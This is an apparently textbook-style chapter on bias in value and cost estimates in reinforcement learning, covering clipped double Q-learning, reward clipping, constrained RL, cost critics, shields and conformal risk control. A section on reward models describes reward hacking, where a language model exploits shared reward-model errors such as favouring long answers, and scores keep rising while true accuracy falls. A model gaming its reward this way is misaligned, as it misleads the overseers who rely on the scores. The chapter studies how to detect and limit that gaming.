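A system that keeps gathering data can discover its optimistic errors by acting on them, though this may cause harm, whereas its pessimistic errors can last because it avoids the actions it undervalues. This seems to favour optimism where mistakes do little harm, but with neural networks the correction is often too slow. The policy searches over a large range of actions, so it can find another overestimated action as soon as experience has corrected the last one, and the errors meanwhile spread through the update targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore concludes that underestimation is usually the less dangerous error when a policy learns from a critic. Underestimation may slow improvement, but overestimation can drive the policy towards actions that are worse than estimated.

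### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning, which picks an action with one set of estimates and values it with the other, updates one of the two sets, Q₁ or Q₂, at random at each step. When it updates Q₁, the target is

target = r + γQ₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁ in s′

Suppose three actions are all worth 10. Q₁'s estimates for them are 9, 10 and 13, and Q₂'s are 11, 9 and 10. Ordinary Q-learning with Q₁ would use the highest estimate, 13. Double Q-learning also picks the third action but uses Q₂'s estimate for it, which is 10. If the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁, this estimate is right on average for the chosen action. When the actions' true values differ, it can still be too low for the best action, because the action with the highest Q₁ estimate is sometimes a worse one.

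Independence between the two estimators is hard to achieve in practice. Double DQN, a common neural-network version of Double Q-learning, trains one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found overestimation in all but one. They then trained two sets of estimates that shared most of a network, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

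Sharing fewer layers between the two estimators reduced the bias but did not always improve play. Compared with Double DQN, the typical score was 31 percent higher with most layers shared, 32 percent with fewer shared, and 23 percent with two separate networks, which often underestimated. On 11 of the games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each estimator its own store of training data. Overestimation fell again, but the separate networks played much worse, perhaps because each learned from less varied data.

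### Taking the smaller estimate

*Clipped double Q-learning*, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, suits continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. The policy proposes an action a′, both critics value it, and the target uses the smaller value:

target = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

As with the low ensemble estimates used on fixed data, if the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is 0.56 too low on average, so the method replaces an optimistic error with a pessimistic one.

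That figure assumes that the policy chose the action independently of the critics' errors. In practice, the policy moves towards actions that a critic overestimates, and the two critics share some of their errors. The table shows the average error of the minimum when all actions are equally good. A positive error means the estimate is optimistic.

| How the policy picks the action | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
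|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.56 | −0.40 | 0 |
| The best of ten according to Q₁ | −0.05 | +0.67 | +1.54 |

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates does not guarantee a pessimistic estimate. If the policy searches hard and the critics were trained on the same data, it may only reduce the overestimation.

### Turning the minimum into a dial

The smaller of two estimates is their average minus half the gap between them, and half the gap is also their standard deviation. The minimum is therefore a special case of

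cautious estimate = average − β × standard deviation

With β = 1, the formula gives the minimum of the critics' estimates, so estimates of 10 and 14 give 10. For the same estimates, β = 0 gives the average of 12, β = 2 gives 8, and β = −1 gives the optimistic 14. A designer can therefore use β to choose how far the result shifts from the average and in which direction.

The same β can produce different penalties in ensembles of different sizes. If the critics' errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the expected penalty at β = 1 rises from 0.56 with two critics to about 0.92 with ten. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) avoids this by using the average gap between pairs of critics. Subtracting half of that gap from the critics' mean gives the minimum when there are two critics, and the expected penalty stays at 0.56 as more are added.

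A fixed β can leave a lasting bias. If the standard deviation of the critics' estimates stays at 1 everywhere, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty lowers every target by 0.99. Each target also includes the next state's lowered value, so the reductions accumulate until the estimates settle 99 too low. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) shows that the bias disappears only if the critics' estimates converge or β falls to zero. On standard simulated tasks, the estimates continued to differ. Pessimism worked better for a simulated humanoid and optimism for a hopping robot.

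Cetin and Celiktutan also found that the bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even repeated runs of the same task, and concluded that no fixed penalty could remove it. Their method raises β when it estimates that the targets are too high and lowers it when it estimates that they are too low. This estimate assumes that the critic's values for recorded actions are correct on average. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan warn that adjusting β on the critic's own training data can overfit, so they set it using a small set of data not used to train the critic. This check still only tests whether successive estimates are consistent with each other, so it can miss an error that they share.

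### The 2024 comparison of 64 designs

By 2024 the minimum was standard, although researchers had mostly tested it on a narrow range of tasks. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared it with techniques that stabilise neural networks in general. They started from Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning method, and combined three choices, each with four options:

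- a correction for value bias: none, clipped double Q-learning, or one of two methods that adjust β during training
- a constraint on the critic network: none, weight decay, layer normalisation or spectral normalisation
- a way to keep the networks able to learn: none, periodic resets, or one of two other techniques

This gave 64 designs. The team trained each ten times on 14 tasks, with either 2 or 16 learning updates per step. Seven tasks, mostly walking and running, came from the DeepMind Control Suite, and seven came from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm handles objects. The team measured overestimation by comparing the critic's values with the rewards that followed when they ran the policy.

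Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a network to a standard average and spread, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Adding a correction for value bias generally made performance worse when a design already included a network constraint or resets. Clipped double Q-learning helped with locomotion in the Control Suite but hurt performance considerably in MetaWorld. Within the Control Suite, though, it also hurt performance on a hopping task and a four-legged running task, and the other techniques repaired the damage only on the running task.

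Overestimation was still a problem, since runs with more of it tended to score lower. Much of it probably came from unstable network training, which layer normalisation addresses directly. Taking the minimum lowers the resulting values but does not fix the instability.

The main study used exact positions and speeds as inputs. In a small follow-up with camera images and three runs per task, layer normalisation lowered the score on one task from 173 to 88 and raised it on another from 75 to 116. Designers can't assume layer normalisation will replace pessimism everywhere.

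### Newer ways to set or replace the dial

Work on humanoid robots supports the link with layer normalisation. *FastTD3* (2025) found that the minimum generally did better than the average when the network had no layer normalisation. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) added layer normalisation and found that the average did better. They compared the two on one walking task over rough ground, and later ran policies from their improved method on real robots.

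The policies were trained in simulation, where a fall injures nobody, and had finished learning before they controlled a real robot. The result supports using the average for training under those conditions, but it does not show that the average is safe for a robot that learns among people.

Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, replace the minimum with a weighted mixture. Their method trains a second, smaller estimate that lies near the bottom of the range of values for the recorded actions in a state. The target is

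target = r + γ × [(1 − ω) × ordinary estimate + ω × low estimate]

If the ordinary estimate is 20, the low one is 8 and ω = 0.1, the combined value is 18.8. The method improved on its baselines in simulated control tasks, but the designer must still choose ω to suit the amount of overestimation. The low estimate also comes from the critic's values, so if the critic overestimates every action by the same amount, the combined value is too high by that amount.

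Another approach uses a single critic that predicts how widely the total reward may vary and subtracts a multiple of that variation from its value estimate. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that this reduces overestimation without a second critic. But natural variation does not shrink as data accumulate, so the penalty can remain after the system has learned an action's average value precisely. That may suit a designer who wants to avoid variable outcomes, but the remaining penalty does not correct for uncertainty about the average value.

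*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that too large a penalty can make the worse of two actions score higher, as it did for the robot crossing the yard. A system that is still learning could correct this mistake by trying the rejected action, but the penalty keeps it from trying that action.

The best setting also depends on how much the environment has changed since the system was trained. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on fixed records and then let them continue learning through trials. The most pessimistic policy received the most reward when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic policy did when the physics and rewards changed. The proposed system keeps several policies and chooses among them according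 to the current state. However, it measures success by reward, and a changed environment is also where an optimistic policy has the least information about hazards. In a safety-critical system, it would be better for this further learning to happen in a supervised trial than in normal operation.

### Other kinds of clipping

Engineers also use "clipping" for limits on targets, rewards and the weight of past data. These limits keep training stable, but each can introduce its own bias.

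#### Limiting targets

If no reward is above 1 and γ = 0.99, no value can be above 100. Clipping targets at 100 removes impossibly high ones, but it can also make the average target slightly pessimistic when the true value is near 100. If the true value is 99 and the targets are equally often 94 and 104, clipping lowers their average from 99 to 97.

The lower limit matters more for safety. If a crash is worth −500 and the designer sets the limit at −100, the critic overestimates the crash's value by 400 points. Some critics have both limits built in because they spread their predictions over fixed intervals. A team that uses one should check that the lowest interval includes the worst outcome. *FastDSAC* (2026) instead uses a critic that predicts a bell curve and learns its width.

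*FastDSAC* also describes a limit that moves with the estimate, keeping targets within a distance b of the critic's current value. Suppose a manoeuvre earns 1 point in 999 of 1,000 attempts and loses 999 points in the other, so its true average is zero. With b = 10, the learned average settles at about 0.99 because the rare loss counts as a loss of only about 9 points.

#### Limiting rewards

A team may clip every reward to between −1 and +1 so that the same settings work for tasks with different scoring. Suppose a shortcut earns a delivery robot 1 point on 99 of 100 trips and leads to a collision worth −500 on the other. The average reward is about −4, so the robot should avoid the shortcut. After clipping, the collision is worth −1 and the average becomes +0.98, close to the highest possible reward.

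This error is optimistic because the largest reward in magnitude is a loss. Clipping a rare, very large gain would produce a pessimistic error. Dividing all rewards by 500 keeps the numbers small without changing how bad a collision is relative to a successful trip. Alternatively, the team can estimate collisions separately from the other rewards.

#### Limiting the weight of past data

When a system learns about a new policy from an old policy's data, it can weight each record by how much more often the new policy would take the recorded action. If the old policy overtook 1 percent of the time and the new one overtakes 50 percent of the time, each record of overtaking gets a weight of 50. If overtaking has an average cost of 20 and not overtaking costs nothing, the estimated cost is 0.01 × 50 × 20 = 10, which is the new policy's true average cost.

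Engineers often cap the weights because a few records with such large weights can make the estimate swing widely. A cap of 10 lowers the estimated cost to 2, which is an optimistic error. The same cap on a rare action with a large reward would make its value too low, which is a pessimistic error. A designer therefore needs to check which events receive the largest weights before deciding whether a cap is cautious.

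### Reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to score responses. People don't normally rate each new response during this training, so a fixed reward model's optimistic errors go uncorrected. If it scores long answers too highly, the language model learns to write long answers and keeps receiving high scores. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

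The effect of an error in the score depends on both its size and the strength of training. A common method penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength λ. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the total is 1. If a response's score is too high by 1, it becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when λ = 1, but 55 times as likely when λ = 0.25. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show that the resulting loss of true reward depends on the error in this exponential way.

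#### What an ensemble can catch

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine several reward models: take their average score, take their lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Taking the lowest score avoids overestimating a response as long as at least one model does not overestimate it.

| Response | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
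|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Good, but the models disagree | 6 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Bad, and all models overrate it | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both cautious rules lower the score of the first response. But every rule ranks the third response highest, and the lowest-score rule gives it the largest lead over the good response. Penalising disagreement can therefore push a language model towards errors that all the reward models share.

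Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding 3 to all of one model's scores for that prompt changes none of the comparisons. The lowest score might then come from whichever model's scores happen to be lower overall. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

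One experiment used 25 reward models for each task and model size, built from five separately pretrained models. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on two of the tasks, two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles of five reward models worked better than a single model, especially when the five differed in pretraining rather than only in the final stage of training. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble did worse than the other ways of combining scores. Ensembles did not remove the errors their members shared, so language models trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality still wrote ones that were too long.

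Pretraining several models takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that some researchers reduce it by giving one shared network several outputs. This also reduces the differences that made Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles useful.

#### What shared errors leave

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a team averages more reward models, the language model's true reward approaches the level it would reach if trained on the average of all such models. That level is the best achievable if the reward models' errors cancel, but if the reward models share a bias, the language model learns it no matter how many the team adds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) observed this kind of failure when several evaluators judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined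 score kept rising.

No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores a response at 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with a shared error of 3. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general. It also reports that four judges reduced random error only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. If the correlation between judges stayed the same, an unlimited number of them would reduce random error only as much as 1.8 independent judges would.

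In a further test, five judges each scored 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems. Using the lowest score or the variance-penalised score instead gave 10.8 percent in each case, a difference well within chance. A perfect judge would have succeeded on about 37 percent. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), so the ensemble helped, but the cautious rules added no clear benefit. The solutions came from a small model that seldom answered correctly, which limits how far the result extends.

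An outside check, such as comparing answers with known solutions, can expose the shared error. Afrin and Shihab used such a check to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much the selected response's score could overstate its quality. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

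## Raising cost estimates so that danger is not understated

Most of the corrections so far lower a value estimate. When a system uses a separate cost critic to predict harm, caution means raising the critic's estimate. The size of the correction also matters more, because the system compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the system looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is no more than a limit d. Designers define the cost to suit the task, such as one unit for every step in which a simulated robot moves too fast. The limit usually applies to the average, so a limit of 25 allows one run in 100 to have a cost of 2,500 if the other 99 have none. A designer who can't accept this can instead limit the average cost of the worst few percent of runs, a measure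 called *conditional value at risk*.

Many methods turn the limit into a penalty. The policy maximises

value estimate − λ × (cost estimate − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. As the first section's example showed, an estimate on the wrong side of the limit moves this penalty in the wrong direction. If that continues until λ reaches zero, the system ignores cost completely.

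If the cost limit is 25 and a critic underestimates every cost by 8, the system behaves as if the limit were 33, even if the critic ranks every action correctly. Wu and colleagues note that the ideal multiplier λ is infinite when the estimated cost is above the limit and zero otherwise. A team can avoid part of the problem by setting λ from the costs observed in recent runs. The critic's errors still matter, because the policy relies on it to identify dangerous actions.

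Selecting actions with low estimated cost tends to favor those whose cost is underestimated. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* measured this bias in two established methods, one that uses a multiplier and one that solves the constrained problem directly. The researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several tasks.

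### The sign trap

An engineer used to taking the smaller of two value estimates may do the same with two cost critics, which makes the system less cautious. If the critics estimate costs of 10 and 14, the cautious choice is 14. Other forms of pessimism used for value estimates also need to be reversed when applied to costs.

| Cautious change to a value estimate | Cautious change to a cost estimate |
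|---|---|
| Take the smaller of two estimates | Take the larger |
| Subtract k standard deviations from the average | Add k standard deviations |
| Lower the values of unfamiliar actions | Raise their costs |
| Drop the highest predicted outcomes | Drop the lowest |

The last row applies to critics that predict a range of possible totals instead of one average. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) pools such predictions from several critics, then drops the highest for reward and the lowest for cost. Suppose the pooled cost predictions are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 24, with an average of 8. Dropping the lowest raises the average to 10. Dropping the highest, as the method does for reward, would instead lower the average to 4 and remove the only prediction of a serious accident.

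Taking the smaller of two critics' cost estimates adds to the bias from selection. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimated cost of ten according to the first critic, and the two critics' errors are independent, the smaller estimate for that action is on average 1.59 standard deviations too low. Taking the larger estimate is the right correction, but it can still be too low if the errors are correlated, just as the minimum of two value estimates can still be too high.

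*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* tested the larger of two networks' cost estimates on two navigation tasks. Using the larger estimate reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which the researchers attribute to the remaining correlation between the networks.

Some software stores costs as negative rewards, so a cost of 14 becomes −14. The combined estimate should then be the minimum of the critics' predictions, because the lowest number represents the greatest harm. An engineer can check any implementation by changing one critic's prediction to indicate more danger and confirming that the combined estimate never indicates less.

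### An upper bound from an ensemble

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, estimates cost as the ensemble's average plus k standard deviations. They had first tested a standard learning method with a multiplier but without the added standard deviations. It badly underestimated cost and often broke the limit.

The value of k had a large effect. With k = 0, CAL never settled within the limit on two tasks where a simulated robot must press buttons while avoiding hazards. Larger values generally lowered the cost, but very large ones also lowered the reward. On one of the button tasks, the intended upper bound was not above the true cost early in training, because costs were too rare for the critics to learn from.

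CAL has a second component that lets the margin shrink during training. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the upper bound and the limit, which is equivalent to replacing λ with

max(0, λ + c × (upper bound − d))

where c is a positive setting. Suppose λ = 2, c = 0.1 and the limit is 25. If the upper bound is 35, the multiplier used is 3, which pushes the policy back more strongly. If the upper bound is 15, the multiplier used is 1, which prevents needless caution while λ is still coming down.

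The policy then swings less from one side of the limit to the other. As it collects more data on similar behaviour, the critics come to agree about that behaviour and the upper bound moves towards the true cost. Performance swung severely with c = 0, while the reward improved much more slowly with a very large c.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots and is meant to give each advertiser a target return. The platform could update the policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3 percent of cases, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. CAL's caution did not make it less useful than the other methods, but a miss rate of 17 percent would be far too high if each miss injured someone.

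### Adding cost near remembered hazards

An ensemble raises cost estimates where its members disagree, which may not be where the danger is. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* proposes MICE, a method that raises them near states where the system has already incurred a cost.

It keeps a memory of unsafe states from the previous round of training and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones. A remembered state at distance l contributes

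0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

and the extra cost is the square root of the ten contributions added together, which the method then rescales. Before rescaling, ten remembered states at a distance of 0.03 give an extra cost of about 2.3. At a distance of 0.1 they give about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 only 0.1.

The update target for the cost critic becomes

target = cost + β × extra cost + γ × estimated cost from the next state

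MICE adjusts β during training by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs that followed in sampled runs. It raises β when the estimates are too low and lowers it when they are too high. It also multiplies β by γⁿ, where n is the number of updates, so that the extra cost eventually disappears.

The researchers compared MICE with four other methods on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. They trained each method six times for 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. MICE broke the cost limit much less often than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. When they repeated the test with 1,000 episodes, the bias in MICE's cost estimates was close to zero.

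#### Why a constant is not enough

To test whether any increase in cost would work, the researchers replaced MICE's extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the reward compared with MICE. The constant of 5 made every situation look more dangerous than the constant of 3 did, but it led to more violations, so a larger margin did not guarantee a safer policy. The results appear only as training curves, so the exact difference is unclear.

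The following example shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 14 and a robot has two routes.

| Route | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Estimate plus 3 | Estimate plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowded | 45 | 20 | 9 | 12 | 14 |

If the designer adds nothing or 3 to both estimates, both routes appear to be within the limit, and the robot takes the clear one because its reward is higher. If the designer adds 5 to both, only the crowded route appears to be within the limit, so the robot takes the more dangerous route. Adding 11 to the crowded route's estimate alone would correct it and rule that route out. The MICE paper did not test whether this explains its result, but the example shows that a designer has to choose where to add a margin as well as its direction and size.

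#### What MICE cannot promise

MICE learns about a hazard only after the system has encountered it or something similar. That is acceptable in a simulation, but not if the first accident could kill someone. For driving, the researchers suggest filling MICE's memory from existing records.

The fading of the extra cost is also a weakness. With γ = 0.99, γⁿ is about 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500. If the critic still underestimates cost by then, adjusting β can do little about it. The proof that the estimates converge to the true costs requires this fading. It also assumes a finite table of states and that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

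MICE has a proven bound on how far one update can take the policy over the cost limit, but the bound is loose. With the paper's settings, it is about 1,400 times the largest average change in estimated cost that the new policy makes in any state, minus a term for the extra cost. If that largest change is 0.1, the new policy could exceed a cost limit of 25 by up to 140, before subtracting that term. The good results in simulation are therefore stronger evidence for MICE than the bound is.

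### Optimism about reward with pessimism about cost

A system that is pessimistic about everything may never try a better policy, while one that is optimistic about everything will try dangerous ones. In theory, a system that is still learning can combine the two by choosing the policy with the highest

reward estimate + reward uncertainty

among those for which

cost estimate + cost uncertainty ≤ d

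Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot can choose from three routes.

| Route | Reward | Cost | Highest plausible reward | Highest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 ± 2 | 10 ± 2 | 52 | 12 |
| B | 48 ± 10 | 15 ± 6 | 58 | 21 |
| C | 60 ± 10 | 22 ± 9 | 70 | 31 |

A robot that is optimistic about both reward and cost takes C, which may break the limit. One that is pessimistic about both takes A and learns nothing about the others. The combined rule selects B. If B turns out to be worse than A, the robot loses some reward but stays within the limit, and its estimate for B improves.

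If every true cost is below its upper bound, every policy the system tries has an expected cost within the limit, even during training. Optimism about reward affects only the choice among permitted policies, so overestimating reward can reduce the reward earned but not safety.

The system also needs a policy to start with. Before it has any data, the upper bound on every policy's cost may exceed the limit, in which case the rule permits none of them. Theoretical work usually assumes that the designer already knows one safe policy. The further that policy's cost is below the limit, the more the system can experiment.

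Suppose the best policy has an estimated cost of 25, exactly at the limit, with an uncertainty of 5. Its upper bound of 30 exceeds the limit, so the system can't use it in every run. If the known safe policy has a cost of 5, the system can use the best policy in 80 percent of runs and the safe one in the rest, since 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25. If the safe policy has a cost of 23, the best policy's share of runs falls to about 29 percent. As the uncertainty shrinks, that share rises towards 100 percent. Mixing policies makes sense for costs that a designer is willing to average over runs, such as wear on a machine, but makes little sense if a single run could be fatal.

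The guarantee also depends on upper bounds that hold for every policy, which an ensemble of neural networks does not provide because its members can share an error. The rule may also exclude a safe policy indefinitely. The robot can learn about C without taking it only if C shares stretches of road with A or B, or if someone tests it under supervision.

#### Exploring in a driving simulator

Li and colleagues built COX-Q, a practical system that departs from this theory by using an optimistic estimate of cost, as well as of reward, when it looks for promising actions to try. Its caution comes from how it trains the cost critics and how it limits each experiment.

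If the predicted cost is below the limit, COX-Q changes the policy's usual action in the direction that appears to increase the reward, stopping where the average predicted cost would reach the limit. For example, if the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and a full change would add 4, COX-Q makes half the change. If the predicted cost is above the limit, it tries only changes that appear to both increase the reward and lower the cost.

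Li and colleagues trained COX-Q in three driving scenarios and tested each finished policy in 2,000 runs. In the overtaking scenario, COX-Q had 99 collisions and always finished in time. A version that used the same kind of critics but explored differently had 97 collisions and ran out of time in 887 runs, so it was far less useful and not noticeably safer. During training, it collided or left the road 3,215 times, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q.

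| At the intersection | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 2,000 test runs | 23 | 12 |
| Collisions and departures from the road during training | 739 | 1,123 |

At the intersection, COX-Q did better than CAL in the final test but had more accidents while learning. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in a simulator, but it would not be on a public road. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so such small differences in the test results could be due to chance.

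None of these policies met the cost limit, which Li and colleagues set at 0.01, with a cost of 10 for each collision or departure from the road. COX-Q had 14 such events at the intersection, an average cost of 0.07 per run before discounting. When a system cannot reach the limit, training becomes an attempt to minimize the cost, and the result should not be described as satisfying a safety constraint.

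In separate navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the critics still underestimated cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimated cost was the main obstacle in such tasks, and that the exploration method mattered less. Their rule for stopping an experiment relies on the predicted cost, so it gives little protection while that prediction is too low.

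### Raising costs when the data are fixed

When a system learns from fixed records, optimism about reward serves no purpose because the system can't run the experiments that would correct it. Methods for this setting are usually pessimistic about both reward and cost.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the smaller of two estimates for reward and an ensemble's upper bound for cost. It also reverses the sign of conservative Q-learning, so that training raises the cost estimates of actions the policy prefers. When the upper bound is well below the cost limit, the method tries only to increase reward. When the bound is well above the limit, it tries only to reduce cost, and in between it does both.

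The real margin therefore depends on the strength of the training term, the number of standard deviations in the upper bound, and the width of the zone around the limit. As with the cancer estimates, small allowances at each stage can add up to a large one that nobody chose. A team using such a method should compare the final estimate with observed costs before adding another allowance.

The method stayed within the cost limit on all four running tasks in the main comparison. CPQ, an older pessimistic method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, was too cautious on one task and dangerous on another. On the first, it had no cost, but its reward was lower than that of the worst episode in the records. On the second, its cost was 14.7 times the limit.

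Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, apply pessimism only to actions that look unsafe or unfamiliar. They score each recorded action by the largest cost that follows it within a set number of steps, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. If a collision has a cost of 1, a collision 13 steps later gives a score of 0.51. Actions that score above a threshold count as unsafe. A second model generates further unsafe and unfamiliar examples, and training raises their cost estimates and lowers their reward estimates.

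Lowering the threshold makes the method treat more actions as unsafe. The table gives the reward and cost for three tasks. A cost above 1 breaks the limit.

| Threshold | Car driving in a circle: reward / cost | Robot reaching goals: reward / cost | Four-legged robot running: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
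| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

For the robot reaching goals, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 cut the cost by more than half and slightly raised the reward. The next stricter threshold cut the reward by almost two thirds, although the cost at 0.50 was already well within the limit. For the running robot, the strictest threshold removed all the reward and prevented no more harm than the second strictest.

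No single threshold was best for every task. At 0.75, only the car stayed within the limit. At 0.50, all three did, but the car lost a third of its reward. A designer who must use one threshold for several tasks will therefore have to set it for the most dangerous task and lose reward on the others.

### Cost critics as shields

A cost critic can also serve as a *shield*, which checks a finished policy's actions just before the system carries them out. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) designed a shield for systems that adapt to a new task by using a record of their earlier attempts, without further training.

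The shield tracks the remaining cost budget. For each action that the policy proposes, it takes the highest future cost predicted by any critic in an ensemble. An action whose predicted cost fits the remaining budget keeps its full weight, and any other action has its weight multiplied by e^−(predicted cost − remaining budget). If the remaining budget is 5 and three actions that are equally likely under the policy have predicted costs of 4, 6 and 9, the shield selects them with probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 percent. More than a quarter of the time, it therefore still selects an action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget.

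Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded and unshielded policies on 100 test tasks in each of five simulated environments. For a four-legged robot, the shield cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the average reward from 248 to 324. In two navigation environments, the shield raised costs at first and lowered them only from the second or third attempt, a delay that matters if the first attempt can injure someone.

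In the fifth environment, with a running robot called HalfCheetah, the shield cut the average cost by 81 percent, from 1.84 to 0.35, but cut the reward by 39 percent. The budgets ranged from 0 to 5, so the unshielded policy's cost was already below the average budget. Much of the reward was therefore lost to a cost reduction that many of the budgets did not require. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too cautious there because its model of the robot's movements had the largest prediction errors.

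Kwon and colleagues prove that the gap between the remaining budget and the lowest predicted cost shrinks in one step by at most the sum of two error terms, one for the critic and one for the model's predictions. This holds only if the system takes an action whose gap is at least as large. If the gap is 1 and the two errors add up to 0.1 per step, the guarantee lasts only ten steps. They do not present the shield as a safety certificate.

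#### When no action is permitted

Sometimes every proposed action has a predicted cost above the remaining budget. The actions may all be unsafe, or the cost estimates may be so pessimistic that they rule out safe actions too. A stricter version of the shield normally blocks every action above the budget, but in this case it takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

The standard version does not signal when every action is predicted to exceed the budget. If the budget is 5 and the predicted costs are 15, 16 and 19, it selects the three actions with the same probabilities as before, 72, 27 and 1 percent, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' excess costs. The system should therefore check separately whether any action fits the budget, and record each time none does.

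The designer also has to decide in advance what the system will do then. A delivery robot in an empty yard can stop and call for help, but stopping may be dangerous for a car on a motorway, so the car's fallback needs a cost estimate too.

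## Sizing the margin with held-out data

Most of the margins described so far depend on a setting that designers guess or tune by trial and error, such as the number of standard deviations added to a risk estimate. A team that has labelled cases it did not use in training can instead use them to measure how cautious its threshold has to be.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to choose a threshold so that an expected error rate stays below a target α. To limit misses, a team does the following:

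1. It collects n hazardous cases that the model has not seen, called calibration cases, and records the estimated danger of each.
2. For any threshold, it gives a case a loss of 1 if the system would miss it and 0 if the system would act.
3. It orders the possible thresholds from the most cautious (the lowest) to the least cautious.
4. It takes the least cautious threshold for which (n × observed loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

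With 199 hazardous cases and a target miss rate of 5 percent, the condition is (misses + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.05, so the team can accept at most 9 misses. That is an observed miss rate of 4.5 percent, which leaves a margin of half a percentage point. With 1,999 cases, the team could accept 99 misses, or 4.95 percent. The team doesn't have to choose the margin, because the condition determines it and makes it smaller as data accumulate.

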